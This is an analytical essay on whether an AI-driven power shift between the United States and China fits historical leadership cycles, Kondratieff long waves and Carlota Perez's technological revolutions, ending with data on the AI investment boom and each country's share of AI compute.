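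### Would the same conditions hold in a shift driven by AI?

Few of the conditions that helped Britain and the United States now hold between the United States and China.

| Condition | Britain and the United States, about 1900 | The United States and China today |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of kinship | Growing, between two elected governments | Little, between an elected government and a one-party state |
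| A more threatening rival elsewhere | Yes, in Europe | No rival as strong as China, though Russia threatens American allies |
| Places in dispute | Of minor importance to Britain | Taiwan and nearby seas, close to American allies |
| The older power's allies in the region | None against the United States | Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia |
| Likely cost of war | Defeat, and probably the loss of Canada | Possible nuclear destruction |

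Schake thinks that, for a peaceful transition, the old leader has to believe the newcomer shares its interests and values, and few Americans believe that of China. Britain could also leave the western hemisphere to the United States without abandoning an independent ally there, whereas the United States would break promises to several allies if it left East Asia to China. Layne, whose study of 1895 stressed calculation, compares the United States and China to Britain and Germany before 1914 in *The Shadow of the Past*.

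Nuclear weapons, however, make war between the United States and China less likely. Britain in 1896 feared losing a war, while the United States and China each have to fear the destruction that even a war they won would bring. The Cold War is the closer precedent in one respect, since the United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war despite having little kinship and many disputes. It is not a precedent for a change of leader, because the Soviet Union never overtook the United States.

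The shift from British to American leadership took about fifty years, from the Venezuelan boundary dispute of 1895 to the end of the Second World War, and the slow pace probably helped keep it peaceful. Disputes arose one at a time, and after each concession Britain could see whether the Americans would demand more. Warships took years to build, and other countries could see them being built. A new generation of politicians had time to get used to the idea of American leadership before it arrived.

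A shift in power driven by AI might be much faster, though the slow spread of earlier technologies is a reason to doubt it. Suppose a rising state's share of the two countries' combined power climbs from 40 to 60 percent. If this takes fifty years, its rival loses 0.4 percentage points by putting off a confrontation for a year. If it takes five years, the rival loses 4 points, ten times as much. The rival's leaders would also have less evidence about how the rising state meant to behave. Germany faced something like this in 1914, when its generals expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one within three years, and many argued for fighting while they could still win.

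A faster shift in power does not always make war more likely. Governments might not recognise a sudden shift in time to act, particularly if it took place inside a few companies' data centres. And a state that can still destroy its rival's cities may not feel forced to fight for its survival.

The country losing ground might also be the challenger. If AI widened the American lead, the United States would be an established power growing stronger, and China's chances of catching up would shrink. Chan notes that neither Allison's idea nor power transition theory covers this situation. Japan in 1941 is a closer parallel than Britain in 1896. The United States had cut off Japan's oil, and Japan's leaders attacked a much stronger country because they expected their position to keep getting worse.

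## Do leadership cycles and long waves exist in the data?

By Modelski's timetable, the next decisive phase of world politics begins in 2026. That date matters only if the cycles are real, and researchers who have looked for cycles that recur at regular intervals have mostly failed to find them. Long-cycle writers have answered the main objections with varying success.

### Too few cases

The most serious objection is that there are hardly any cases. Modelski lists five cycles and four leaders, and Wallerstein lists three hegemons. Goldstein, in *Defining Long Cycles*, counts at most ten long waves in five centuries, and adds that in a real sense there is only one case, because there has been only one world history. Ordinary statistical tests estimate how often a pattern would appear by chance in a sample from a larger population, but the five cycles are not such a sample. They are also not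 independent, since each leader inherited trade routes, institutions and enemies from the one before.

Goldstein compared rival cyclical theories and kept the one that best fitted the historical record, instead of testing one theory against chance. This can show which cyclical theory fits best, but not whether it fits better than a model with no cycle.

The cases may also be a poor guide to the future because the world has changed. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued in the 1980s that trade had given countries such as Japan and West Germany a cheaper way to grow than conquest. If he is right, even five identical cycles would be weak evidence about a sixth.

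### Dates and leaders chosen afterwards

With so few cases, one decision about dates can create or remove a cycle. Modelski's global wars begin in 1494, 1580, 1688, 1792 and 1914, and the gaps of 86, 108, 104 and 122 years look fairly regular. Gilpin's begin in 1618, 1792 and 1914, with gaps of 174 and 122 years. *The Ceaseless Wheel of World War*, a master's thesis by Southworth (2025), points out that Modelski leaves out both the Thirty Years' War and the Seven Years' War of 1756–1763, which was fought on several continents and may have killed well over a million people. Adding both wars to Modelski's list changes the gaps to 86, 38, 70, 68, 36 and 122 years, which no longer fit a cycle of about a hundred years.

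Long-cycle writers can reply that they count wars for leadership at sea. That is a good reason to leave out the Thirty Years' War, but a weaker reason to leave out the Seven Years' War, in which the British navy defeated the French navy and Britain took Canada. The Seven Years' War did not change the leader, but neither did the wars of 1792–1815, which Modelski counts.

Southworth also tested whether the gap might be long because governments become readier for a great war once nobody in office grew up with the last one. Southworth scored 92 monarchs, ministers and generals on their early exposure to war. The scores matched the theory only loosely, and the sample was too small to settle the question.

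Scholars also disagree about who the leaders were. *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* reports that Wallerstein and a co-author began their series with Habsburg Spain in 1979, but that Wallerstein had dropped Spain by 1983. Modelski preferred Portugal to Spain because Portugal seized the trade routes between Europe and Asia, while Spain "operated on the fringes". The long-cycle school's test for a world power is half of the world's naval strength. Thompson's naval figures, which the same chapter reports, support Modelski on Portugal but raise doubts about Britain's first term.

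| Leader | Years with more than half of world naval capability | Total years |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1502–1544 | 43 |
| Dutch Republic | 1608–1619, then scattered years to 1642 | 20 |
| Britain, first term | 1719–1723 | 5 |
| Britain, second term | 1809–1812, 1814–1834, then scattered years to 1890 | 35 |

Britain averaged 47 percent between 1714 and 1750, so its first term fell just short of the threshold for much of that time. But the result depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Silverberg (2005), in *When is a Wave a Wave?*, recalculated the periods of naval dominance from the same data using six thresholds. In the middle range, where the system spends most of its time, dominance came in irregular stretches separated by gaps rather than in a clean cycle.

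Modelski also changed which periods counted as upswings. In the early 1980s he called 1913–1946 an upswing, although it included the Great Depression, and 1946–1973 a downswing, although the industrial countries were growing unusually fast. He was going by inflation, which was low in the later period. In the chronology that he and Thompson later based on the output of leading sectors, 1945–1973 is a time of high growth. The switch made sense because their theory is about industries, not prices. But if a theory fits the same quarter-century equally well as a downswing and as an upswing, neither fit is much evidence for it.

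### Do ships and industry point to the same leader?

Under Modelski's theory, the same state should have both the strongest navy and the lead economy. Between the 1890s and the First World War, however, the United States had the more productive economy and Britain had the larger navy. Long-cycle writers can reasonably reply that a rising state needs time to turn industrial profits into ships, but they do not say how long the delay should be, so a gap of almost any length could fit the theory.

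Even measures of the same thing can disagree. Mandle compares two sets of naval data for 1865. Modelski and Thompson's counts only the main types of warship and gives Britain 58 percent of the world's seapower, enough to qualify it as a world power. The other adds up the tonnage of a wider range of ships and gives Britain 28.5 percent, which is far too little to qualify.

Which country leads today also depends on the measure. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) averages a country's share of the world's military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. On this index, China overtook the United States around the turn of the century, and by 2016 it had 23.1 percent to America's 13.3 percent. In naval tonnage, however, the United States led in 2020 with 40.8 percent to China's 9.5 percent. CINC gives a lot of weight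 to population and steel, and according to research that Mandle cites, it predicts who will win a war only slightly better than chance.

Thompson also found that changes in the concentration of naval power did not follow the long wave. By 1984 both he and Modelski were treating the leadership cycle and the long wave as separate processes that influence each other. This made the theory more plausible but removed one of its original explanations for why a leadership cycle should last as long as two long waves.

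### Forecasts

In the 1980s, the cyclical theorists Modelski and Wallerstein did not pick China as the next challenger. Modelski thought it would probably be the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991. Wallerstein expected Japan and western Europe to compete for the succession, but Japan's growth stalled in the 1990s and western Europe never became a single military power.

Modelski did better on timing. In 1981 he denied that the United States had lost its position as the leading economy, and he expected the phase in which its power would disperse to come decades later. China's fastest gains did come after 2000. But one good forecast for one country, alongside a wrong one about its rival, gives the theory little support.

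Some defenders say the theory was never meant to forecast. Mandle, for example, uses the long cycle to compare historical periods. That is a fair use, but the theory can then be tested only on the past events from which Modelski built it.

### Why is a fifty-year wave hard to find?

Long waves should be easier to test than leadership cycles, because economists have yearly figures for prices and output. The usual method is **spectral analysis**, which treats a data series as the sum of regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each length accounts for. If output rose and fell every fifty years, the results would show a peak at fifty years.

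The method works best when a wave has repeated many times, but Goldstein found production figures only from about 1790 onwards, which leaves little more than 200 years of data. A 50-year wave would repeat only four times in 200 years. The method also cleanly separates only wavelengths that fit into the record a whole number of times, which for 200 years of data are 200, 100, 67, 50, 40, 33 years and so on. It therefore cannot reliably tell a 50-year wave from one of 45 or 57 years.

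Economic growth is another obstacle, because researchers must remove the upward trend before looking for waves, and different ways of removing it give different results. Kondratieff fitted a trend to each series and then smoothed what was left with a nine-year moving average. Hecht (2023), in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, recalls that Eugen Slutsky, who worked under Kondratieff in Moscow, proved that a moving average of purely random numbers can produce regular-looking waves. A smoothed graph is therefore poor evidence for Kondratieff's waves, though Slutsky's proof does not show that they were false.

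Silverberg gives a more specific reason to doubt these patterns. In many economic and political series, slow swings are larger than fast ones and no particular length stands out. The flow of the Nile is similar, with wet years tending to follow wet years and dry years dry ones, in runs of no fixed length. Silverberg argues that the strongest apparent wave in such a series will always be about half as long as the record. Twentieth-century economists had 100 to 150 years of statistics and found waves of 50 to 60 years. The argument works less well against Modelski, whose leadership cycle is supposed to last about 110 years, because half of his five-century record is 250 years.

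### What have the tests found?

Silverberg ran a spectral analysis of the concentration of naval power since 1494 and found no peak at 110 years. Deaths in wars between great powers from 1495 to 1975 showed no 50-year peak either, although they clustered much more than chance would produce. Nathaniel Beck had reported in 1991 that the war series had no strong periodic component. In *Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France*, Diebolt found that no short or long cycle dominated French economic data for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

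Beck held that a cycle is meaningful only if its length is fixed. Goldstein disagreed, arguing that social cycles are more like breathing, which repeats without keeping exact time. He defined a long wave as two alternating phases of varying length, and said that if prices, output and wars rise and fall together around the world, they probably have a common cause. Silverberg objected that almost any series can be divided into stretches above and below its average, so if the stretches can be any length, nearly every series counts as cyclical.

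Goldstein's results also depend on what he measured. Of his 55 economic series, 28 were prices and only 10 were production. Researchers have generally accepted long waves in prices more readily than long waves in output, but the leading-sector theory requires waves in output. Thompson counted how often Goldstein's dates wrongly predicted whether production would grow faster or slower in the next phase. They were wrong in 14 of 34 trials, not much better than chance. When Goldstein allowed production to run ahead of or behind the other series, the dates were wrong in 10 of 37 trials, but two series accounted for most of the improvement, and the errors for British national output rose from zero to three.

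Wavelet analysis can test for cycles that come and go. If a series follows a four-year cycle for fifty years and then a six-year cycle for another fifty, spectral analysis will find both cycles, but only wavelet analysis will show when each occurred. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Soares (2011), in *Cycles in Politics*, applied wavelet analysis to Goldstein's war data. They found a cycle of about 60 years in the severity of great-power wars, but only from the early 1700s to the mid-1800s, and a cycle of about 30 years in the twentieth century.

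This gives some support to Goldstein, who proposed a cycle that changed over time. But 150 years covers only two and a half 60-year cycles. The result was significant at the 10 percent level, and a method that examines many cycle lengths and dates will find some patterns of that strength by chance. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues also found little support for Goldstein's claim that war regularly comes before inflation.

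The best recent evidence for a fifty-year wave is Hecht's. He used an unobserved-components model, which estimates the trend and the short, medium and long cycles together, so he did not have to remove the trend first. He found a long cycle of about fifty years both in Kondratieff's original data and in much longer British series from the Bank of England, which are a real improvement on the old evidence. But this kind of model assumes that cycles exist and then estimates their length, so it is better at measuring a wave than at showing that one exists.

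Wars and other shocks can also be mistaken for waves. Metz's *Do Kondratieff waves exist?* (2011) uses British GDP per head from 1830 to 2006 to illustrate why unusual years and breaks in the trend matter. Two world wars, a depression and a long post-war recovery would look like a down phase followed by an up phase even if no cycle connected them.

Thompson avoided many of these problems by replacing regular waves with a succession of S-curves. He had objected in 1990 that spectral analysis requires strict regularity and longer records than exist. S-curves can vary in length, so the failure to find a fifty-year wave is no longer evidence against the theory. However, the theory no longer predicts when the next cluster of new industries will arrive. It could still be wrong, for example if new industries turn out to be scattered evenly over time, or if the country that leads in them gains nothing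 from it.

### Was America declining in the 1980s?

Judgments about American decline can depend heavily on the choice of starting year. In the 1980s many scholars thought American leadership was ending or had already ended. Wallerstein dated the end to 1967, and Kennedy warned of overstretch. Evidence for this view included the end of fixed exchange rates, defeat in Vietnam, and the growth of Japanese and German industry.

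Their best figure was the falling American share of world manufacturing, which Bairoch estimates at 44.7 percent in 1953 and 31.5 percent in 1980. But the share had been 31.4 percent in 1938, so much of the fall was a return to the pre-war level as other countries rebuilt.

The political scientist Bruce Russett made a similar case in a 1985 article subtitled "Is Mark Twain Really Dead?" He argued that the United States was still stronger, economically and militarily, than Britain had been in the nineteenth century. He also argued that a smaller share of resources need not mean less control over outcomes, because the United States had used its early strength to build institutions and spread ideas that kept working in its favour.

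Two years later the British political economist Susan Strange objected to measuring a country's power only by what it produces at home. American firms also made goods in Europe, Asia and Latin America, and the United States could borrow in its own currency. She thought power lay in shaping how other countries obtained security, credit, goods and knowledge, and that the United States still led in all four. She blamed the disorder of the 1970s and 1980s on how the United States used its power, not on a lack of it.

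Events over the following fifteen years favoured Russett and Strange. But their kind of argument has a weakness. Influence over credit or knowledge is much harder to measure than shares of steel or ships, so someone determined to deny that a leader is declining can nearly always find a form of power in which it is still ahead.

### Is America repeating Britain's decline?

Mandle tries to answer the question for the present by choosing measures in advance, then using them to compare Britain and Germany from 1885 to 1914 with the United States and China since 2000. The study fits a straight line to each country's scores to test whether they rose or fell by more than chance would explain. Besides CINC and naval tonnage, it uses military spending per soldier and "material military power", which averages a country's shares of naval, air, land, and missile and nuclear strength.

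Mandle expected both leaders to decline on every measure and both challengers to rise. The table gives each country's share of the world total at the start and end of the period. The dates vary because the available data cover different years.

| Measure | Britain, 1885–1914 | Germany, 1885–1914 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | 21.6% → 13.8% | 11.4% → 15.8% | 15.3% → 13.3% (2002–2016) | 15.4% → 23.1% (2002–2016) |
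| Naval tonnage | 29.9% → 31.8% | 5.7% → 13.7% | 44.6% → 40.8% (2010–2020) | 4.8% → 9.5% (2000–2020) |
| Material military power | 18.4% → 20.0% | 5.7% → 12.6% | 21.3% → 19.6% (2000–2022) | 5.5% → 7.6% (2000–2022) |

The challengers rose in similar ways, but the leaders declined differently. Britain's only clear decline was on CINC, and its share of naval tonnage rose because it kept building ships to stay ahead. The United States declined on CINC and at sea, but its fall in material military power was not statistically significant. Mandle concludes that the long cycle describes the rise of challengers better than the decline of leaders, which is a problem for a theory that is supposed to explain both.

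American spending per soldier rose from about $222,000 in 2000 to $438,000 in 2016, and Chinese spending rose from about $15,000 to $62,000. The gap in dollars widened, but the ratio fell from about 15:1 to 7:1.

Mandle also extended the naval trends to 2040, when the United States would have 36.6 percent of the world's tonnage and China 14.2 percent. Even if the United States were at the bottom of its forecast range and China at the top, the United States would still lead by 28.6 percent to 17.1 percent.

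Straight-line forecasts miss changes of pace, though, and these use data that end in 2020 and leave out China's third aircraft carrier. Measuring by tonnage also favours the country with the most large carriers. Mandle cites an estimate that China's navy will have more missile-launch cells than America's by 2027.

A more basic limit is that Mandle compares the United States with only one earlier decline, chosen because a world war followed it. The comparison can show whether today resembles 1885–1914, but not whether such periods usually end in war.

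### Mechanisms without a timetable

The evidence against regular cycles does not count against the processes that are supposed to drive them. Followers copy leaders, power grows unevenly, and new industries tend to slow down as they mature. Researchers can test each of these processes without dating a cycle, as Reuveny and Thompson did with the leader's new industries. Silverberg's results are consistent with this, since wars and innovations that cluster at irregular intervals can produce long rises and declines of no fixed length.

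The length of time a country has led therefore doesn't determine when it will lose its lead. Britain's two terms as leader don't imply that the United States will get a second, and nothing in the data marks 2026 or 2050 as a turning point. How long a lead lasts depends on how fast other countries learn, whether the leader starts the next important industry, and how much it spends on staying ahead. AI could change all three, in either direction.

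## Where does AI fit among long waves and technological revolutions?

A leading power renews its lead by dominating a new set of industries, so it matters whether AI is a new set or only the latest part of the information industries that American firms already lead. Most writers on this question start from the work of Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan scholar of innovation. Perez studies how each group of technologies spreads through an economy rather than regular swings in output, so the weak statistical evidence for fifty-year waves counts less against her theory than against Kondratieff's.

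### Five revolutions, each with a crash in the middle

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, defines a technological revolution as a cluster of connected technologies and industries that can transform the whole economy. It usually includes a cheap input that everybody uses, such as oil or microchips, and new infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster and cheaper. It also brings what Perez calls a techno-economic paradigm, the best-practice way of organising production that spreads with the new technology. For example, managers learned to make standard goods in large hierarchies under mass production, and to work through flexible networks in the information age.

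Perez's *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages* (2012) counts five revolutions since the eighteenth century.

| Start | Revolution | Core country | Bubble | Recession | "Golden age" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Textile machinery and canals | Britain | Canal mania | 1793–97 | The "great British leap" |
| 1829 | Steam and railways | Britain | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
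| 1875 | Steel and heavy engineering | Britain, United States, Germany | London's lending to Argentina, Australia and the United States | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in the United States |
| 1908 | Oil, cars and mass production | United States | The 1920s boom | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States | Post-war boom |
| 1971 | Information and communications | United States | Dotcom mania and the credit boom before 2007 | From 2007 | None yet |

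Each revolution opens with an installation period of two or three decades. Profits in the old industries are falling, so investors fund many experiments in search of something new, while governments mostly stay out of the way. Investors put in too much money and the bubble bursts, but the canals or railways remain. Inequality also grows. The richest tenth of Americans received nearly half of all income just before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, but only about a third in the 1950s and 1960s.

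After the crash comes a turning point, usually a recession, and then a deployment period in which the technology spreads to every industry. Perez thinks markets cannot bring this about alone, and that governments have to restrain finance and give more people the means to buy the new products, as the welfare state and strong unions did after 1945 for cars and refrigerators. The recession lasts until they do, and Perez partly blames the length of the 1930s slump on resistance to Roosevelt's New Deal. The technology does not determine which institutions a country adopts, since democracies, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union all used mass production.

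### Windows of opportunity for latecomers

Perez and the economist Luc Soete argued in 1988 that each change of paradigm opens a "window of opportunity" for poorer countries. Perez explained further in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target* (2001) that a newcomer can enter an industry most easily at the very beginning or the very end of its life. At the beginning, much of the knowledge is available in universities, nobody has much experience, and investment costs are fairly low. Later, established firms' experience, patents and large markets shut newcomers out. Once the technology is mature, the work is so routine that cheap labour is enough to get in, but little profit or room for improvement is left.

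During the twenty years or more that one paradigm takes to replace another, a country that is behind has two ways to catch up. It can learn from the old industries and use the new methods to improve them, as Japan did with cars and South Korea did with steel and ships. It can also go straight into the new industries, as South Korea did with memory chips. Meanwhile, the leading countries have to "unlearn" habits that made them rich and write off equipment that still works. In the leapfrogging model, high wages discourage the leader's firms from adopting the new technology, while Perez puts more weight on habits and past investment.

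A window of opportunity does not guarantee a new leader. Britain was at the centre of both the canal and railway revolutions, and the United States of both mass production and computing. Many early entrants into microelectronics failed when they had to grow. Perez attributes the one complete change of leader to timing. Ford launched the Model T in 1908, about a decade before the steel revolution matured in Europe, so in her account Americans started on the next revolution while Europeans were still benefiting from the last one.

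### Is AI the end of the fifth revolution or the start of a sixth?

Perez thinks AI belongs to the information revolution. She describes it as a possible third leap within that revolution, after the microprocessor and the Internet, because it depends on both and, like them, mechanises mental work. She compares it to plastics, which reached industry in the 1930s, midway through the age of mass production. Nylon and synthetic rubber spread to nearly every industry and ruined some countries that exported natural materials, but they did not start a new revolution. In Lebdioui's interview *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, published in October 2025, she still called AI "the latest addition" to information technology.

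Others disagree. Burnett's online essay *Understanding Technological Revolutions* follows Perez closely but treats AI as the core of a new surge. Yang and Yang's *Why the great surges of developments are different*, first published in Chinese in 2020, places the world in an overlap between the fifth and sixth revolutions. Battelle Media's *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* (2025) frames the choice in Perez's terms for the start and midpoint of a revolution.

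| | AI as a late stage of the information revolution | AI as the start of a sixth revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Closest precedent | Plastics in the 1930s | The Model T in 1908 or the microprocessor in 1971 |
| Present phase | A long turning point | The early years of a new installation period |
| After a crash in the next few years | A golden age, if governments reform finance and spread the gains | More upheaval, with the main crash probably still to come |
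| Opening for latecomers | Narrow, because established firms have the experience and capital | Wide, because nobody has much experience |

In the 2025 interview, Perez gave three tests for a revolution. It must raise productivity and cut costs across the economy, its technologies must draw on skills that reinforce one another, and it must bring a new infrastructure that widens markets. She thinks green technology fails the second test because an expert in solar panels is not necessarily an expert in wind turbines. AI probably passes that test but is weakest on infrastructure, because customers reach its new and enormous data centres over the existing Internet.

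Perez's point that AI depends on earlier digital technology is less convincing, because cars needed cheap steel and microprocessors need electricity, yet she counts both as the start of new revolutions. She also accepts that a technology can be a forerunner, as computers were in the 1950s, and that AI could prepare the way for a sixth revolution centred on biotechnology, nanotechnology or other fields. AI might therefore be a late part of one revolution and an early part of the next.

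Several developments would help to settle the question:

- The older digital industries could run out of customers and improvements, as mass production did around 1970. This would favour a sixth revolution.
- AI's largest gains could come in biology, materials and robotics, and not in software and office work. This would also favour a sixth.
- Firms could give up the flexible networks of the Internet age for a very different way of organising work, such as small staffs directing large teams of AI agents. This would be a new paradigm in Perez's sense.
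- A long and widely shared expansion could follow the next crash, with AI as only one part of it. This would favour Perez's view that AI is a late stage.

The American digital giants are still very profitable, which supports Perez. The costs of building AI also look more like those of an industry in its middle years than a new one. Training GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020, GPT-4 cost about $100 million by 2023, and estimates for later models run from $500 million to $1 billion. Few latecomers can pay that, although adapting an existing open-weight model costs far less.

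### The golden age that has not arrived

If AI is a late stage of the information revolution, that revolution has had a very long turning point. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, recounts how Perez changed her dates. Her 2002 book treated the dotcom crash as the turning point, and she later extended it to include the financial crisis of 2008. In 2012 she wrote that a golden age was ready to begin, but in 2019 she wrote that there had been two frenzies and still no golden age. By 2025 she said that both the installation period and the turning point had lasted longer than in any earlier revolution. The earlier turning-point recessions in her chart lasted between two and fourteen years. The current turning point has lasted 19 years if it began in 2007, and 26 if it began in 2000.

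In a 2022 note in her *Articles and Blogs* list, Perez attributed the delay mainly to China and to global finance that had become disconnected from the rest of the economy. She also argues that governments responded to both crashes by giving the financial system cheap money instead of reforming it. Her explanation is plausible, but if a turning point can last as long as governments put off reform, no length of delay would disprove the theory.

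Yang and Yang make this their main objection. They argue that the theory wrongly predicts a turning point after two great crashes because it underrates ideas, interest groups and social policy, and overestimates how easily institutions change. They also cite the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that American wages have lagged far behind productivity since the 1970s. Allen's work raises doubts about the first revolution too. British wages stagnated for about sixty years from 1770, through both the canal mania and the "great British leap", so most workers did not share in any golden age during that period.

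Other phases fit poorly as well. Perez's chart ends Europe's recession in 1933, but rearmament and war followed. The chart puts the Belle Époque after the panics of the 1890s, whereas in the interview she dated it from 1871, four years before her own start date for the steel revolution. Her scheme also conflicts with Thompson's chronology, in which the information industries have been in their high-growth phase since 2000, a period when Perez thinks a golden age has failed to arrive. Thompson would agree with her that AI's first boom falls within the information wave, since he starts the next wave in 2030.

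### Does the AI boom look like an installation period?

Perez expects the AI boom to end in a crash. "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash," she said in The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025). The same column put spending on data centres by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at $750 billion over 2025 and 2026, and cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 95 percent of companies reported no return on their investments in generative AI. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, listed the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England among those warning about share prices. Some investors distinguish a "good" industrial bubble, which leaves useful equipment behind, from a "bad" financial one, and Thornhill thought the world was probably living through both.

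The timing of past crashes is some help in placing AI. The canal panic came 22 years after its revolution began, the railway panic 19 years, the panics of the 1890s 15 years, the 1929 crash 21 years and the dotcom crash 29 years. If a sixth revolution began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, a crash in 2027 would come after only five years, much too soon to fit this pattern. But the count could just as well start in 2012, when neural networks began to beat other methods at recognising images, and the gap would then be 15 years, within the earlier range.

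AI companies are spending heavily ahead of income, as expected in an installation period. In mid-2025 investors valued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at $300 billion, about 25 times its yearly revenue of $12 billion, and it signed a $300 billion computing agreement with Oracle. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was reportedly losing $1 billion a month. In the working paper *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, the economist Storm called the boom a bubble that would be expensive when it burst and singled out "circular" deals, in which, for example, a chip-maker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is.

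Revenue has since grown very fast. Fortune (November 2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, reported from a securities filing that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss was $567 million, about three cents for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. These results are much healthier than the 2025 figures suggested, and customers probably find the models useful, since their spending grew about twelvefold in a year.

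The risk is that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, or less than three if revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter for another year. But growth had already slowed from 144 percent the quarter before. A company that has to pay for computing whether or not customers come is also exposed in much the same way as one that has borrowed. Perez worries about debt more widely, and thinks a burst AI bubble could set off a larger crisis because world debt is between three and four times world output.

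A crash might also leave less behind than earlier ones did. Railway lines lasted for generations, but AI chips go out of date within several years. The buildings and power lines around them will last longer. In a social media post, Perez (2025) noted that no earlier bubble was discussed so much before it burst, and she wondered whether that could change the outcome.

### Is the boom a sign of American decline?

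In Perez's scheme, a financial frenzy comes in the first half of a technological revolution. Timcke's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* (tripleC, 2026) treats the AI boom as part of America's "hegemonic autumn", a phrase from Arrighi's theory that a leading power turns to finance when its industries stop being profitable. Timcke dates the American turn to the 1970s and notes that finance's share of corporate profits rose from 10 percent in 1980 to 40 percent in 2006.

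On this account, idle money has gone into AI because nothing else pays enough. Timcke adds an argument from Marx, who held that only labour creates profit and that returns therefore fall as firms spend more on machines for each worker. AI companies spend vast sums on machines and employ few people. Competition and free open-weight models hold down their prices, so Timcke doubts that they can recover the cost of training. The boom would then end in large losses and speed up American decline. Timcke does not expect China to take over soon, because it depends on foreign chips and its households spend too little to drive world demand. Timcke instead forecasts a long period without a clear leader.

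Timcke concedes that data centres are real productive investment and that the boom mixes renewal with decline, but the evidence for renewal is stronger than the article suggests. Much of its argument about profits uses figures from 2025, when Anthropic's yearly revenue was $5 billion. By the middle of 2026, as Timcke also reports, it was $47 billion. Timcke expects a glut of computing capacity, but Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests a shortage now, though a glut could still follow.

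A financial boom alone is also weak evidence that a leading power is in decline. Britain's lead was widest during the Victorian boom, which came after its railway mania, and America's best decades came after the crash of 1929. The lending boom of the 1880s fits Arrighi's account better, because London was financing railways and ports in other countries, including the United States, which would later replace Britain as the leading power. Most American AI money is staying in the United States. Private AI investment there was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the figure for China, and the country has nearly 5,500 data centres, far more than any other. If the boom collapses, American investors will take large losses, but most of what they paid for will still be in the United States.

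## Is AI the next leading sector?

AI is growing as fast as a leading sector should, and the United States dominates most of it. AI has not clearly sped up growth in the rest of the American economy, although past technologies took decades to do so. Thompson also expects a lead economy to pioneer a new source of energy, and China has a better claim to that than the United States.

### How fast is AI growing?

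The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 150 percent a year since 2024. By comparison, American car output grew about 50 percent a year between 1908 and 1916, the early years of the Model T.

Growth in computing power overstates the industry's growth because it reflects better chips as well as more chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in one quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, while their combined computing power doubled. Spending grows more slowly still, though very fast for such a large category. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that American investment in computers and related equipment was rising at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

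Revenue is better evidence that customers want the product. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) reported that the top AI companies were tripling their revenue every year. Anthropic's revenue has since grown much faster, increasing twelvefold in the year to the third quarter.

Computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since. On Thompson's S-curve, a slowdown could mean the fastest phase is ending. But Epoch AI found no statistically significant slowing since 2024, and thinks any dip may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The industry's output still more than doubles every year, so it is not close to levelling off.

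### Who dominates it?

The former Pentagon official Colin Kahl wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. Other estimates differ, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to work out which country chips went to, and included the chips China makes for itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner, so chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia count as American. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* compared the large chip clusters used to train and run models, and counted notable new models. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the business-data company WireScreen, covers where the most advanced AI chips are made.

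| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that firms control (Kahl) | January 2026 | About 70% | About 10% |
| Compute by country of arrival (Epoch AI) | 2022–2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| Compute by owner (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | – | Just over 5% |
| Chip clusters (Segal) | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Notable models from the United States, China and Europe (Segal) | 2024 | 69% | 26% |
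| Advanced AI chips by place of manufacture (WireScreen) | 2025 | About 3% | About 1% |

The Chinese figures are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese compute as a lower bound because China discloses little about its systems. Epoch AI's count by owner also leaves out chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Its middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Adding them would raise China's share from just over 5 percent to about 8 percent, which is still far behind.

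The American share is also rising. Using Epoch AI's data, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that 78 percent of new compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026. China had 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Part of this gap comes from American export controls rather than commercial success, so a policy change could narrow it. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers.

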